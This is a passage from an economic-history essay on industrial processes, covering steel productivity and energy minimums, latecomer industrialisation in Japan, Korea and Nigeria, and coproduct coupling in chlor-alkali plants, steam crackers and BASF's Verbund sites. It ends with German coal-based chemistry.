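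Competition from the minimills also forced the integrated works to improve. By 2002 the surviving integrated producers were on average as productive as the minimills. The integrated process was therefore not obsolete, and comparing averages in the 1970s would have been a poor basis for abandoning the country's blast furnaces, because the integrated average was lowered by many obsolete plants.

In later figures, growth in steel productivity depends heavily on the measure used. FRED's *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* puts the index of output per hour in American iron and steel mills at 35.9 in 1987 and 100 in 2017, so labour productivity nearly tripled in thirty years. Productivity across all inputs grew far more slowly, because steelmakers cut labour much more than their total use of inputs. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Productivity growth craters in iron and steel mill industry*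 puts growth in this broader measure at 2 per cent a year in the decade to 1999 and 0.6 per cent in the decade to 2007.

### Energy and the thermodynamic minimum

Energy use is easier to compare between countries, but the type of plant still matters. The world's steelworks use an average of about 21 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of steel. Making steel from ore takes about 24 GJ, counting the fuel that power stations burn to supply electricity, and melting scrap takes about 10. A country that made half its steel each way would average 17 GJ and would seem far more efficient than one that used only ore, even if every plant in both countries were equally good. Raising all steelworks to the best practice for their type would probably save around a fifth of the energy.

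Even the best plants need a minimum amount of energy. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least 6.6 GJ per tonne of metal. For aluminium the minimum is about 29 GJ. These figures are differences in Gibbs free energy, the least work any process could use to turn the starting material into the product. The best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

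A good aluminium smelter uses about 47 GJ of electricity per tonne of metal and consumes carbon electrodes that would release about 13 GJ if burnt, for a total of 60 GJ. Much of the excess over 29 GJ becomes heat as the current passes through the molten salt in which the oxide is dissolved. That heat leaks out through the sides, and some leakage is useful because it lets a crust of frozen salt form and protect the walls. A blast furnace also uses energy to melt the iron and waste rock, and loses some in the hot gas and slag.

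Getting closer to the minimum energy use usually takes more equipment. Halving the current in a smelting cell halves the resistive loss per tonne, but it also halves the output, so the smelter needs twice as many cells and better insulation to keep them hot. Recovering heat from gas and slag requires heat exchangers, ducts and boilers. Where capital is scarce, it might be reasonable to waste some energy instead of buying this equipment.

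For some metals the chemical minimum is a poor guide to what better plants could achieve. Most copper ore contains sulphur, and burning it off releases more energy than freeing the copper requires, so the minimum is below zero. Miners still have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Titanium production uses far more energy than its minimum, but every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

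### Fewer tonnes from the same list

In these examples, bringing plants up to best practice would cut the volume of inputs by roughly a fifth to a third, and by more where plants are far behind, but it would hardly change the variety of inputs. Output per worker in American blast furnaces rose tenfold between 1884 and 1929, yet Jerome notes that the essential principles were still those of the Middle Ages. The furnaces consumed ore, coke and limestone throughout the period. The best plants used less of each per tonne, but they also needed ore bridges, casting machines and electric controls, which the old plants had managed without.

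Minimills need no ore, coke or blast furnace, but they depend on scrap that was first made from ore. American steelmakers melted 25 million tons of scrap in 1929, and according to Jerome they would have needed twice as many blast furnaces without it. A clean-sheet economy would start with no scrap, and a growing economy needs more steel than it scraps, so it has to keep an ore-based process as well as the electric furnaces and their graphite electrodes.

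Closing the oldest plants does remove an item from the list when they are the last users of a technique. Open-hearth furnaces dominated steelmaking in the early twentieth century but now make well under 1 per cent of the world's steel. Scrapping the last ones would end demand for a few special parts. The oxygen converters that replaced them make steel in under an hour instead of most of a day, but they need a separate plant to extract oxygen from the air.

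## Countries that built their industry late

The owner of an old steelworks compares a new furnace with the one already running, but a country without steelworks has no existing furnace to consider. Countries that industrialised late therefore came closer than any others to building their industry from scratch. Their choices were still limited, because they had to make goods that foreign customers wanted and could buy only the machines that others sold.

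### The advantages of a late start

In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that Germany had borrowed British techniques without the old equipment that held Britain back. One of his examples was the British goods wagon, which was too small for the traffic of his day. The sidings, terminals and loading equipment suited small wagons, so replacing the wagons meant replacing much else. Veblen described such costs as a penalty for having taken the lead.

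The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron extended the argument to other countries in the opening essay of *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He first presented the essay in 1951 (Fishlow 2003, *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*). His main argument was that backward countries industrialised differently from advanced ones, and often faster, because they were backward. They could borrow a large stock of finished inventions, and they did best in industries where techniques had recently changed most. German blast furnaces overtook British ones, and by the early twentieth century those of southern Russia were overtaking the German ones. No country challenged Britain's lead in cotton, where technique was changing more slowly. Large modern plants also needed more money than private owners in a poor country could raise, so banks supplied it in Germany and the state did in Russia.

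Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offered a model of how a leading country could lose its place without anyone making a mistake. Two countries have equal workforces. One leads in manufacturing because it has long experience of the old technique. A new technique then appears that will eventually be better, but is worse at first than the old one in experienced hands. If three-quarters of the world's spending goes on manufactures and the leader makes them all, its wages will be three times the newcomer's. The costs might be:

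| | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old technique | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Leader, new technique | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Newcomer, old technique | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Newcomer, new technique | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |

Firms in the leading country keep the old technique because switching would raise their costs. The newcomer cannot compete by using the old technique, but it can undercut the leader by using the new one. As the newcomer's workers gain experience, their output might rise from 6 units an hour to 20, while the old technique has little room left to improve. Brezis and colleagues assume that the experience a firm gains benefits all its domestic competitors equally, so no single firm in the leading country has a reason to switch early.

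This works only if experience with the old technique is of little use in the new one. If that experience let the leader start the new technique at 20 units an hour, the leader's cost would be 0.15 and the newcomer could not enter. It also requires a large wage gap and a new technique that starts poorly but eventually improves a great deal. Because labour is the only input, the model has no machines and does not address whether a newcomer can do without the leader's machine makers.

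### Japan and the oxygen furnace

In 1952 an Austrian firm introduced the basic oxygen furnace, a converter that later replaced the open hearth. Japan made 4 per cent of its steel in oxygen furnaces in 1957 and 83 per cent in 1968.

A small Michigan steelmaker installed the first American oxygen furnace in 1954. Yet, as ASM International recounts, Bethlehem Steel spent $200 million on a new open-hearth shop at Sparrows Point in 1958. Several economists blamed such decisions for the decline of the American industry. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, replied that growth explained most of the difference between countries in adopting the new furnace. Japan's output rose from 6.5 million tonnes in 1951 to 41 million in 1965, so most of its furnaces had to be new. American firms already had sound open hearths, which by Salter's rule were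 often worth keeping. Tarr quotes an estimate that replacing them would save at most $1.10 a ton in operating costs, for an investment of $18 per ton of capacity. That is a return of about 2 per cent over 20 years.

To compare countries, Tarr divided the growth in oxygen-furnace capacity by the growth in total steel capacity. From 1956 to 1964, this ratio was 132 per cent for the United States and 61 per cent for Japan. It overstates the United States' progress, because replacing an old furnace raises the ratio even when the replacement loses money. But Japan's ratio suggests that much of its new capacity was still of other types, so even a fast-growing industry did not move straight to the newest technique. Tarr also concluded that nobody should have built a new open hearth after 1956. By that standard, Bethlehem was wrong to build more open hearths, although it was right to keep the ones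 it had.

The oxygen furnace does not fit the leapfrogging model well. It was the cheaper choice for a new plant almost from the start, and American experience with blast furnaces and rolling mills remained useful. Japan adopted it early more because the two countries differed in growth and in the age of their equipment than because American skills failed to carry over.

Japan also improved the Austrian steelmaking process it had imported. Early oxygen furnaces spilled slag and gave off dirty gas. In 1962 the steelmaker Yawata introduced an oxygen pipe with several nozzles, which reduced the spilling, and a system to capture and reuse the gas. Nakamura and Ohashi (2011), in *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity*, attribute about 30 per cent of the productivity growth of Japan's oxygen furnaces to these two changes. US Steel and Bethlehem later used them under licence,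 and Japan earned more in royalties than it had paid for the original process.

### Pohang

South Korea had no integrated steelworks when its government decided to build one at Pohang. In 1969 the World Bank refused to finance it. Park Tae-joon, the former general in charge of the project, recalled being told that Korea was "not capable of having an integrated steel mill" (*Empire of steel*, The Christian Science Monitor).

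Japan provided the technology and much of the money. The Asia Business Daily reports that $119 million came from the fund Japan had provided to settle Korean claims from the colonial period. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries helped plan the works, and Nippon Steel and Nippon Kokan supplied the technology. Japanese staff handled nearly everything from specifications and purchasing to start-up, while Korean engineers helped foreign colleagues check the specifications.

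Construction began in April 1970, and the blast furnace produced its first iron in June 1973. The first phase could make about a million tonnes of steel a year. According to The Korea Times (2011), it reached full production in four months, eight months sooner than planned. Lecture slides from Korea University give the construction cost as $287 per ton of yearly capacity, half of what other producers paid. At 10 per cent a year, the capital cost is about $29 per ton, compared with $57 for a works that cost twice as much to build.

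These figures suggest that Pohang had competitive costs within a year of starting up. The company profile *Pohang Iron and Steel Company Ltd* adds that Pohang made profits when American steelmakers, and in one year even Japanese ones, lost money. Profits are weaker evidence than construction costs, because the government owned most of the company and helped it borrow cheaply. Koreans trained in Japan while the first phase was being built, and Abe's *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* treats the second phase, completed in 1976, as the result of what they learned.

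Neither country skipped much of the steelmaking process:

| | Japan after 1950 | Pohang |
|---|---|---|
| Open-hearth furnaces | Built some, then stopped | Skipped |
| Inventing the oxygen furnace | Bought a licence | Bought proven plant |
| Inland sites near old mines | Skipped for new works | Skipped |
| Coke ovens and blast furnaces | Built | Built |
| Oxygen plants and rolling mills | Built | Built |
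| Deep-water ports for ore and coal | Built | Built |

The coastal sites mattered because Japan imported 88 per cent of its ore in 1965, over an average distance of about 5,500 miles. Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan* explains that new steelworks on deep water could take large ore ships, while the old steel districts of the Ruhr and the inland United States could not adapt so easily. Cheaper transport reduced the cost of Japanese steel, but making it still required the same materials.

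### Telephones without landlines

Nigeria had roughly half a million landlines for about 120 million people when its modern mobile networks opened in 2001. By the mid-2020s it had well over 150 million mobile subscriptions and still very few landlines. Most Nigerians therefore got a telephone without a copper line reaching their home.

A landline needs its own pair of wires to the exchange. If each wire is 0.5 mm thick and the exchange is 3 km away, the pair contains about 10.6 kg of copper, while a mobile phone contains perhaps 15 grams. Mobile users share the rest of the network. A handset sends a call by radio to a tower, which passes it to an exchange over a microwave link or an optical fibre. International calls travel through fibre cables on the seabed. The towers need electricity day and night, so operators run them on diesel generators or solar panels and batteries where the grid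 is unreliable.

Skipping landlines saved a great deal of copper, poles and digging, but countries still needed copper for generators, chargers and circuit boards. Mobile phones also need radio chips, lithium batteries and displays, which simple landline telephones do not. Each user required less material overall, but probably a wider variety of it.

Nigeria imported nearly all its handsets and bought its network equipment from firms such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. In the leapfrogging model, the newcomer takes the lead in making the new technology. Nigeria skipped a stage in telephone use without taking the lead in making telephones.

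### A steelworks without coke ovens

Sweden is an old steelmaking country, but the company Stegra is building a works on a new site at Boden, in the far north, that drops a stage Japan and Korea kept. A blast furnace uses carbon from coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Stegra plans to use hydrogen instead, so that the oxygen leaves as water:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

This takes about 54 kg of hydrogen per tonne of iron. Electrolysers, which split water with an electric current, use about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, or 2.7 megawatt-hours per tonne of iron. The first phase is to produce 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year. If all of it came from ore, the electrolysers would need about 770 megawatts on average, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Using some scrap would reduce the power needed.

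The works will make hydrogen in electrolysers, react it with solid ore in a tall shaft furnace, and melt the resulting iron in electric arc furnaces. This equipment takes the place of coke ovens, blast furnaces and oxygen converters. The electrolysers need purified water, nickel and equipment to convert the grid's alternating current to direct current. Other steelmakers have run shaft furnaces on natural gas for decades, so the main novelty is using hydrogen on this scale.

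The plant's supply chain still depends partly on coke ovens. Arc furnaces use graphite electrodes, which manufacturers usually bind with pitch from coal tar, a byproduct of coke making. An economy that closed every coke oven would need another binder. The hydrogen route greatly reduces coal use, but it replaces three kinds of plant with three others, so it does not clearly reduce the variety of plants needed.

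Stegra had not finished its steelworks by early December 2026. Silva's *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra* (2026) reports that the company closed a €1.4 billion financing round in June, but said in September that the cost of completion had risen well above its June estimate. Stegra blamed inflation and the expense of speeding up construction that had slowed earlier in the year. It also replaced its chief executive. El Español's *Suecia busca liderar la industria del hidrógeno* (2026) put the shortfall at €880 million, or about 10 billion kronor. By late November, sources in Dagens PS's *Källor* (2026) put it at 20 billion kronor, more than the whole June round. An adviser appointed by the Swedish government began reviewing the company's finances on 27 November.

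Pohang's builders had an easier task than Stegra's, since they copied a type of steelworks that their suppliers had already built several times. Stegra's overruns suggest that going first can be expensive, but they are not evidence that hydrogen steelmaking fails, because the plant has not made any steel yet.

### Where the machines came from

Latecomers bought their machines from countries that had industrialised earlier. Resources notes that Japan imported much of its steel equipment, mainly from the United States, and that Pohang's came largely from Japan. The Korea Times (2010) explains that most steelmaking technology is in the equipment, so a newcomer can buy it from machinery suppliers. A country that imports a rolling mill still depends on the foundries, machine shops and bearing factories that made it. Suppose a steel industry depends on 1,000 processes, 950 of which only make its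 machines. A newcomer that imports the machines has to build only the other 50 at home, but its steel still depends on all 1,000.

This objection is right about variety, because none of these cases shows that an economy can do without the network of industries that makes its machines. A newcomer that relies on imports also depends on other countries' willingness to sell, as China's chipmakers have found. Japan later escaped this dependence by building a machine industry, not by finding a way to make steel with fewer kinds of machine. Within about 15 years of importing American equipment for its own steelworks, it was supplying complete steelworks to Korea.

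Japan's choice is only weak evidence that there is no simpler way to make steel. Japan and Korea could buy proven machines, so neither had much reason to design a steel industry that needed fewer of them. A proper test would need a country that was cut off from foreign suppliers, had skilled engineers and was trying to keep the number of processes small. Much of the iron made in small backyard furnaces during China's 1958 campaign was useless, but the campaign was not a proper test, because China was only partly cut off from foreign suppliers and the campaign had hardly any skilled engineers.

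The latecomers show that a country need not repeat the order in which techniques appeared. Korea could build oxygen furnaces without first building open hearths, and Nigeria could put up mobile phone towers without first running phone lines to its houses. A builder with no one to buy equipment from might be less able to skip steps. Its first oxygen plant would need compressors and precision valves, and until it could make those, it might have to start with cruder equipment that Korea never needed.

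## Chemical complexes and the products that come together

A steelmaker who closes coke ovens also loses the coal tar they produce. Tar is a coproduct, a substance that a process unavoidably makes along with its intended product. Coproducts link the output of otherwise unrelated goods. For example, when a country makes more plastic pipe, it also gets more of an alkali needed by paper mills, which it must then use, sell or discard.

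### Salt, chlorine and caustic soda

The clearest case is the electrolysis of salt. An electric current passing through brine produces chlorine, caustic soda (NaOH, a strong alkali) and hydrogen:

2NaCl + 2H₂O → Cl₂ + 2NaOH + H₂

The atomic weights set the proportions. The chlorine in this equation weighs 70.9 units, the caustic soda 80.0 and the hydrogen 2.0. Making a tonne of chlorine therefore also produces 80.0/70.9, or about 1.13, tonnes of caustic soda and 0.028 tonnes of hydrogen. Real plants produce between 1.07 and 1.13 tonnes of caustic soda per tonne of chlorine, according to *Production of Chlor-alkali* (2014), a European Union reference document on the industry.

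History influenced which cells chlorine plants used, but not the ratio of caustic soda to chlorine they produced. Until the end of the twentieth century, most European capacity used mercury cells, most American capacity used cells with a porous diaphragm, and most Japanese capacity used cells with a membrane. Membrane cells then rose from 11 per cent of European capacity in 1997 to 59 per cent in 2012, as old plants wore out and concern about mercury pollution grew. All three types yield nearly the same proportions because salt contains one sodium atom for every chlorine atom, and the sodium ends up in caustic soda. A newer cell that feeds oxygen to one electrode makes no hydrogen, but it makes just as much caustic soda.

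PVC, the plastic of drainpipes and window frames, is 57 per cent chlorine by weight. Making the 0.57 tonnes of chlorine in a tonne of PVC also produces about 0.64 tonnes of caustic soda and 16 kg of hydrogen. The usual route to PVC starts from ethylene rather than acetylene. Manufacturers add chlorine to the ethylene, then heat the resulting intermediate to split it into vinyl chloride, the building block of PVC, and another coproduct, hydrogen chloride. The hydrogen chloride contains half the chlorine, so manufacturers combine it with oxygen and more ethylene in an additional process to make more of the intermediate.

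PVC production used a third of the chlorine consumed in the European Union and its close trading partners in 2012. Making the chlorine for PVC also produced about 3.6 million tonnes of caustic soda, roughly as much as the region's paper, metals, food, water-treatment, soap and bleach industries used in total. Demand for chlorine and demand for caustic soda seldom move together. The price of caustic soda fell from almost $1,000 a tonne in mid-2008 to about $15 at the end of 2009.

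Storage does little to smooth such swings. Euro Chlor's *December 2025 Chlorine production* gives European caustic soda stocks at the end of that year as 229,000 tonnes, or about ten days' output. Trade does more, because caustic soda is shipped worldwide. Chlorine is dangerous to move, so in 2012 about 94 per cent of it went to plants on the same or neighbouring sites. Argus' *Chlor Alkali Analytics* (2025) attributes growing demand for caustic soda in South-East Asia to alumina and battery materials, while the largest expansions in India's chlorine-using industries are in PVC.

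### What comes out of a steam cracker

The ethylene for PVC comes from a steam cracker, which has many more coproducts. The cracker mixes hydrocarbons with steam and heats them to about 800 °C for a second or less, so that large molecules break into smaller ones. The most common feed worldwide is naphtha, a light liquid from oil refining. American producers mostly use ethane, a component of natural gas. *Steam Cracking*, an entry in an industry database, gives typical yields by weight when the plant recycles the ethane, propane and butane that come through:

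| Product | From naphtha (%) | From ethane (%) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 33.6 | 77.8 | Polyethylene, PVC, polystyrene, antifreeze |
| Propylene | 15.6 | 2.8 | Polypropylene, acrylics, phenol, acetone |
| Butadiene | 4.5 | 1.9 | Synthetic rubber, an ingredient of nylon |
| Other four-carbon molecules | 4.2 | 0.7 | Synthetic rubber |
| Pyrolysis gasoline | 18.7 | 1.7 | Benzene for polystyrene, solvents, petrol |
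| Methane | 17.2 | 6.3 | Fuel for the cracker's own furnaces |
| Hydrogen | 1.5 | 8.8 | Chemical reactions, fuel |
| Fuel oil | 4.7 | 0 | Fuel |

Industries grew around the coproducts. Polypropylene, now one of the most common plastics, dates from the 1950s, when crackers built for ethylene were already producing propylene with few good uses. Because propylene was cheap, chemists had a reason to look for better uses. Some of the variety in modern plastics may therefore exist because a raw material was available, rather than because no other material would have worked.

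Actual plants stay close to these proportions. PBL's *Decarbonisation options for large volume organic chemicals production Dow Terneuzen* (2022) gives the capacity of Dow's three crackers at Terneuzen in the Netherlands as 1.8 million tonnes of ethylene a year. At the naphtha yields, that much ethylene would come with 840,000 tonnes of propylene and 240,000 of butadiene. The actual capacities are 900,000 and 240,000.

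Operators can shift the mix of products within limits. In one comparison, cracking naphtha hotter and more quickly raised the ethylene yield from 19 to 32 per cent and lowered the propylene yield from 16 to 13 per cent. Operators can also turn ethylene and some four-carbon molecules into propylene in a separate unit, though the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that few crackers include one.

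Changing the feed has a larger effect. Plastics Engineering's *Feedstocks for light olefins* (2026) recommends ethane to producers who want as much polyethylene as possible with the least operational complexity. An ethane cracker is simpler because it makes little besides ethylene, but an economy that also needs rubber and polypropylene must get butadiene and propylene from other plants.

### Matching what processes make to what people want

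The input-output calculation for steel and machines had a unique answer because each industry made one product. With coproducts an exact answer may not exist. This small matrix shows the tonnes of each product that three processes add when they run at a level of one. The lime-soda process makes caustic soda without chlorine, and neutralisation gets rid of it:

| | Salt electrolysis | Lime-soda process | Neutralisation |
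|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caustic soda | 1.13 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a country's customers want 100 tonnes of chlorine and 113 of caustic soda. Electrolysis alone can supply both. If they want the same amount of chlorine but 150 tonnes of caustic soda, the country also has to make 37 tonnes by the lime-soda process. If they want only 80 tonnes of caustic soda, it has to neutralise the extra 33 or find somebody to take them. The country needs a second process in two of the three cases, although it makes only two products.

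In general, Bx = d, where B is the matrix, x lists the levels at which the processes run, and d is demand. Meeting every possible demand for n products exactly takes at least n processes that make the products in different proportions. Even that may not be enough, because no process can run backwards.

Crackers have the same difficulty. Let n be tonnes of naphtha and e tonnes of ethane, and suppose customers want 100 tonnes of ethylene and 40 of propylene:

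0.336n + 0.778e = 100

0.156n + 0.028e = 40

The solution is to use about 253 tonnes of naphtha and 19 of ethane, which also yield about 12 tonnes of butadiene. If customers want 60 tonnes of propylene, no mixture of naphtha and ethane works. Making that much from naphtha alone would take 385 tonnes and produce 129 tonnes of ethylene, 29 more than they want. The country then needs another process, such as removing hydrogen from propane, which makes propylene without ethylene.

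### Ludwigshafen

The German company BASF has organised its largest sites around coproducts. It calls such a site a *Verbund*, or integrated network, because some plants' by-products and waste heat supply others with raw materials and energy. Its oldest site, at Ludwigshafen on the Rhine, dates from 1865. BASF's *Verbund sites worldwide* lists around 200 production plants and about 2,850 km of pipelines there, on 10 square kilometres.

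Integration saves a great deal of fuel. BASF reports that making steam and electricity together saved 10.8 million megawatt-hours of fossil fuel across the group in 2023, an average of 1.2 gigawatts over the year. For 2025, it estimates that combined generation and heat sharing avoided 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with separate fossil-fuelled power stations and boilers. However, integration does not reduce the number of kinds of plant, and it requires extra pipes and heat exchangers.

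BASF has been closing parts of this dense network, even though each plant depends on its neighbours. By the end of 2023 it had shut an ammonia plant, the melamine and fertiliser plants, and the complex that made TDI, an ingredient of foam. It planned further closures in the ammonia and adipic acid chains by the end of 2026. trend.at's *BASF-Stammwerk schrumpft* (2026) reports that full-time posts at the site fell below 30,000 in May, for the first time since 1954.

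The closures partly followed the links between plants, as melamine and fertiliser are both made from ammonia. The rest of the site kept running, and BASF still invests there. In September 2026 it opened a modernised plant for acid chlorides with about 30 per cent more capacity, according to Chemical Online's *BASF Strengthens Production Of Acid Chlorides And Chloroformates With Fully Modernized Plant*. BASF attributes the flexibility of its sites to the many outlets for each product stream. If one customer closes, another can often take more. Lock-in at Ludwigshafen therefore seems weaker than one would expect from the length of its pipelines. But closing a plant at one site does not remove its product from the world's supply web, because other firms still make ammonia and TDI.

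### Zhanjiang, built from nothing

BASF has built a complex on a new site at Zhanjiang in southern China. It announced the project in 2018 and inaugurated the site on 26 March 2026, after spending around €8.7 billion. BASF's *A flagship for chemical production* (2026) reports 18 plants, 32 production lines and more than 70 products. The site's cracker can make a million tonnes of ethylene a year from naphtha, butane and other feeds.

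*BASF Zhanjiang Verbund Site*, another database entry, reports that the cracker supplies ethylene to a polyethylene plant with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes and an ethylene oxide plant with a capacity of 660,000 tonnes. At perfect efficiency the two plants would use about 920,000 tonnes of ethylene, so with real losses they need close to the cracker's full output. The ethylene oxide becomes antifreeze, polyester ingredients and surfactants.

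Some of the propylene becomes acrylic acid, and some reacts with carbon monoxide and hydrogen from a synthesis-gas unit to make butanol and octanol. The acid then reacts with these alcohols to make acrylates for paints and adhesives. Another unit extracts isobutylene, one of the four-carbon molecules, and BASF uses it with formaldehyde to make citral, an ingredient of fragrances and vitamins.

BASF's Zhanjiang site shows what a company can do with a coproduct it would rather not sell. According to BASF's *Petrochemicals*, Ludwigshafen has butadiene capacity but Zhanjiang has none, although its cracker must produce some butadiene. Zhanjiang has a unit that adds hydrogen to four-carbon molecules, presumably turning the butadiene into butenes, which are easier to use or recycle. BASF avoided building a butadiene extraction plant there but had to build this unit instead.

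### Necessity or company habit?

BASF chose an integrated complex at Zhanjiang even though it had no old plants there to protect. This weakens the idea that Ludwigshafen has its form only because plants accumulated there for 160 years, but it gives much less support to the idea that chemistry requires such a form. Zhanjiang is BASF's seventh *Verbund* site, so its engineers were repeating a method they knew. The company also chose products in which it was already strong, such as acrylics.

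Other companies have made similar choices. Dow processes most of its cracker products at Terneuzen. PBL's *Decarbonisation options for large volume organic chemicals production Shell Moerdijk* (2020) describes a Shell cracker that supplies ethylene oxide and styrene plants on the same site and has pipelines to a refinery in Rotterdam. BASF's habits cannot explain those sites. Umweltbundesamt's *Production of Large Volume Organic Chemical* gives more general reasons for integration: flexibility, better use of energy and by-products, and economies of scale. All of these save money, but none is physically necessary.

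A cracker can also work alone. In a European survey, 29 cracker plants shared a site with other activities and 7 did not. At Zhanjiang, some plants ran before the cracker did. The engineering-plastics plant opened in 2022, and BASF's *Zhanjiang* dates the first products from the core of the complex to November 2025, two months before the cracker started. Those plants must have used raw materials from elsewhere.

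The reactions that make ethylene also make propylene, which somebody has to use or destroy. The user is often next door because that costs less, and company habit probably influences what the user makes. If each plant in Zhanjiang were in a different town, BASF would need ships and tanks instead of pipes, but the reactions would be the same. BASF built the complex to make existing products for existing customers, so it tests only the narrowest kind of clean-sheet design. It has 18 plants and Ludwigshafen has about 200, but it also makes a much smaller range of products, so the difference does not measure simplification.

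### Metals that come with other metals

Ores contain mixtures, so mines have coproducts as well. Nassar, Graedel and Harper (2015), in *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply*, examined 62 metals and similar elements. For 38 of them, more than half of world production came as a by-product of some other metal, which they call the host. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution* gives figures for several metals used in solar cells, based on production in 2016:

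| By-product | Host | Share obtained from host | Grams per tonne of host metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | Zinc | about 95% | 51 |
| Germanium | Zinc | about 70% | 7 |
| Cadmium | Zinc | 100% | 1,900 |
| Tellurium | Copper | over 90% | 20 |
| Selenium | Copper | over 90% | 162 |

At that rate, a tonne of tellurium comes with about 49,000 tonnes of copper. A manufacturer of cadmium telluride solar panels therefore depends on both zinc and copper mines, even if the panels contain neither metal. These links are barely visible in production volumes, because the world produces only a few hundred tonnes of tellurium a year.

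The proportions of by-product to main metal are less rigid than those of caustic soda to chlorine in salt electrolysis. Refiners recover less tellurium and germanium than the ores contain, so they could raise output without more mining. They have already raised the amount of indium they recover per tonne of zinc. It is also mainly the by-product that depends on the main metal, since a copper refiner can leave the tellurium in the residue. Salt electrolysis always produces caustic soda along with chlorine.

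For a builder who needs copper anyway, this arrangement may even reduce variety, because tellurium requires only an extra recovery plant, not a separate mine. *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*, a study of copper, cobalt and nickel, notes that most metal-mining projects yield more than one product. But a builder who wants tellurium but not copper would still have to mine copper ore.

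### A builder who does not mind waste

All these couplings constrain only a builder who cares about waste or cost. A builder who cares about neither could make caustic soda without chlorine, or make both and discard one.

The lime-soda process does the former by reacting sodium carbonate with slaked lime:

Na₂CO₃ + Ca(OH)₂ → 2NaOH + CaCO₃

Making a tonne of caustic soda this way takes about 1.3 tonnes of sodium carbonate, and a kiln can turn the calcium carbonate back into lime. The process accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of world caustic capacity in 2000. It is generally unprofitable in Europe but more attractive in the United States because of its natural deposits of sodium carbonate. An economy that needed caustic soda to refine aluminium ore, but no PVC, could therefore do without electrolysis cells and their special membranes and electrodes. Without natural deposits, it would need a plant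 to make sodium carbonate from salt and limestone. The standard method leaves about a tonne of calcium chloride for each tonne of carbonate, so the economy would still have a coproduct to dispose of, though calcium chloride is fairly easy to dump.

A builder who wants PVC but not caustic soda can also dump the surplus. Left in an open pond, caustic soda slowly absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes sodium carbonate. European producers used about 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of chlorine in 2010, or about 2 per tonne of PVC. Discarding the caustic soda doesn't change that figure, but it means the caustic soda can't be used elsewhere in the economy. In the worst case, where the economy needs chlorine and caustic soda in exactly the proportions that electrolysis gives, making each separately and discarding the other would double the salt, cells and electricity needed.

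Surplus chlorine is harder to get rid of because it is poisonous. Neutralising it with the caustic soda from the same cells would use up the product the builder wanted. The builder could burn the chlorine with hydrogen and treat the resulting acid with limestone, but would need extra equipment. Hydrogen is the easiest of the three to waste, and in 2012 European plants released about 12 per cent of theirs into the air.

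In the cracker example, meeting demand for 100 tonnes of ethylene and 40 of propylene exactly took 253 tonnes of naphtha and 19 of ethane. A builder willing to burn the surplus can make the 100 tonnes of ethylene from 298 tonnes of naphtha alone, which yields about 6 tonnes more propylene than needed. This uses about 9 per cent more feed but requires no ethane cracker or gas supply for it.

Zhanjiang provides a rough estimate for a whole complex. Counting the two acrylic acid units as one, the database lists 18 kinds of unit around the cracker, though not quite the same 18 that BASF counts. Three or four of them mainly upgrade coproducts: the units that treat four-carbon molecules, clean up pyrolysis gasoline and extract benzene from it, and perhaps the one that purifies hydrogen. A builder who burned those coproducts could leave out about a fifth of the kinds of unit. The cracker would need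 no more naphtha, but nearly a quarter of the naphtha would become fuel instead of chemicals. Even this saving is possible only if nobody in the economy needs benzene; otherwise the extraction unit or a substitute would have to return.

The other 14 or so exist because customers want their products. A builder who wanted only polyethylene could keep two of the 18, the cracker and the polyethylene plant, and burn everything except the ethylene. Most of that reduction would come from wanting fewer products rather than from tolerating waste. The builder would need about 3 tonnes of naphtha for each tonne of ethylene, or about 1.3 tonnes of ethane where it was available.

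## Making the same chemicals from coal and from oil

A steam cracker starts from oil or gas, but most of its products can also be made from coal. Germany built a full sector for organic chemicals (the carbon compounds in plastics, rubber, solvents and dyes) on coal before 1945, and most of the world built a second on oil afterwards. If the two sectors needed similar numbers of materials and processes, history determined the chemical industry's form but not its complexity.

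### Germany's coal chemistry

In the early 1900s, three German companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, dominated a world chemical industry that mostly made dyes from coal, according to New Left Review's *Petrochemical Empire*. They merged into IG Farben in 1925. Dye makers started from coal tar, which consists largely of ring-shaped molecules. Making plastics and rubber required small, reactive molecules, and the most useful one available from coal was acetylene (C₂H₂). An electric furnace turns coke and lime into calcium carbide, which reacts with water to release acetylene.

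From the late 1920s, Walter Reppe, a chemist at IG Farben's Ludwigshafen works, used acetylene under pressure. Other chemists avoided this because compressed acetylene can explode. Reppe diluted it with nitrogen and packed wide pipes with bundles of narrow tubes so an explosion could not spread. He could then combine acetylene with alcohols to make ingredients for adhesives, with formaldehyde to make butanediol for plastics and rubber, and with carbon monoxide to make acrylic acid for paints. He also joined acetylene molecules into rings, but these compounds found little use.

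IG Farben named its synthetic rubber Buna after butadiene and sodium (*Natrium* in German), the first catalyst used to make it. The main method turned acetylene into butadiene in four steps, by way of acetaldehyde, aldol and 1,3-butanediol. Plants at Schkopau, Hüls and Ludwigshafen made more than 100,000 tonnes of rubber in 1943. IG Farben used slave labour to build a fourth plant at Auschwitz, which never produced any rubber.

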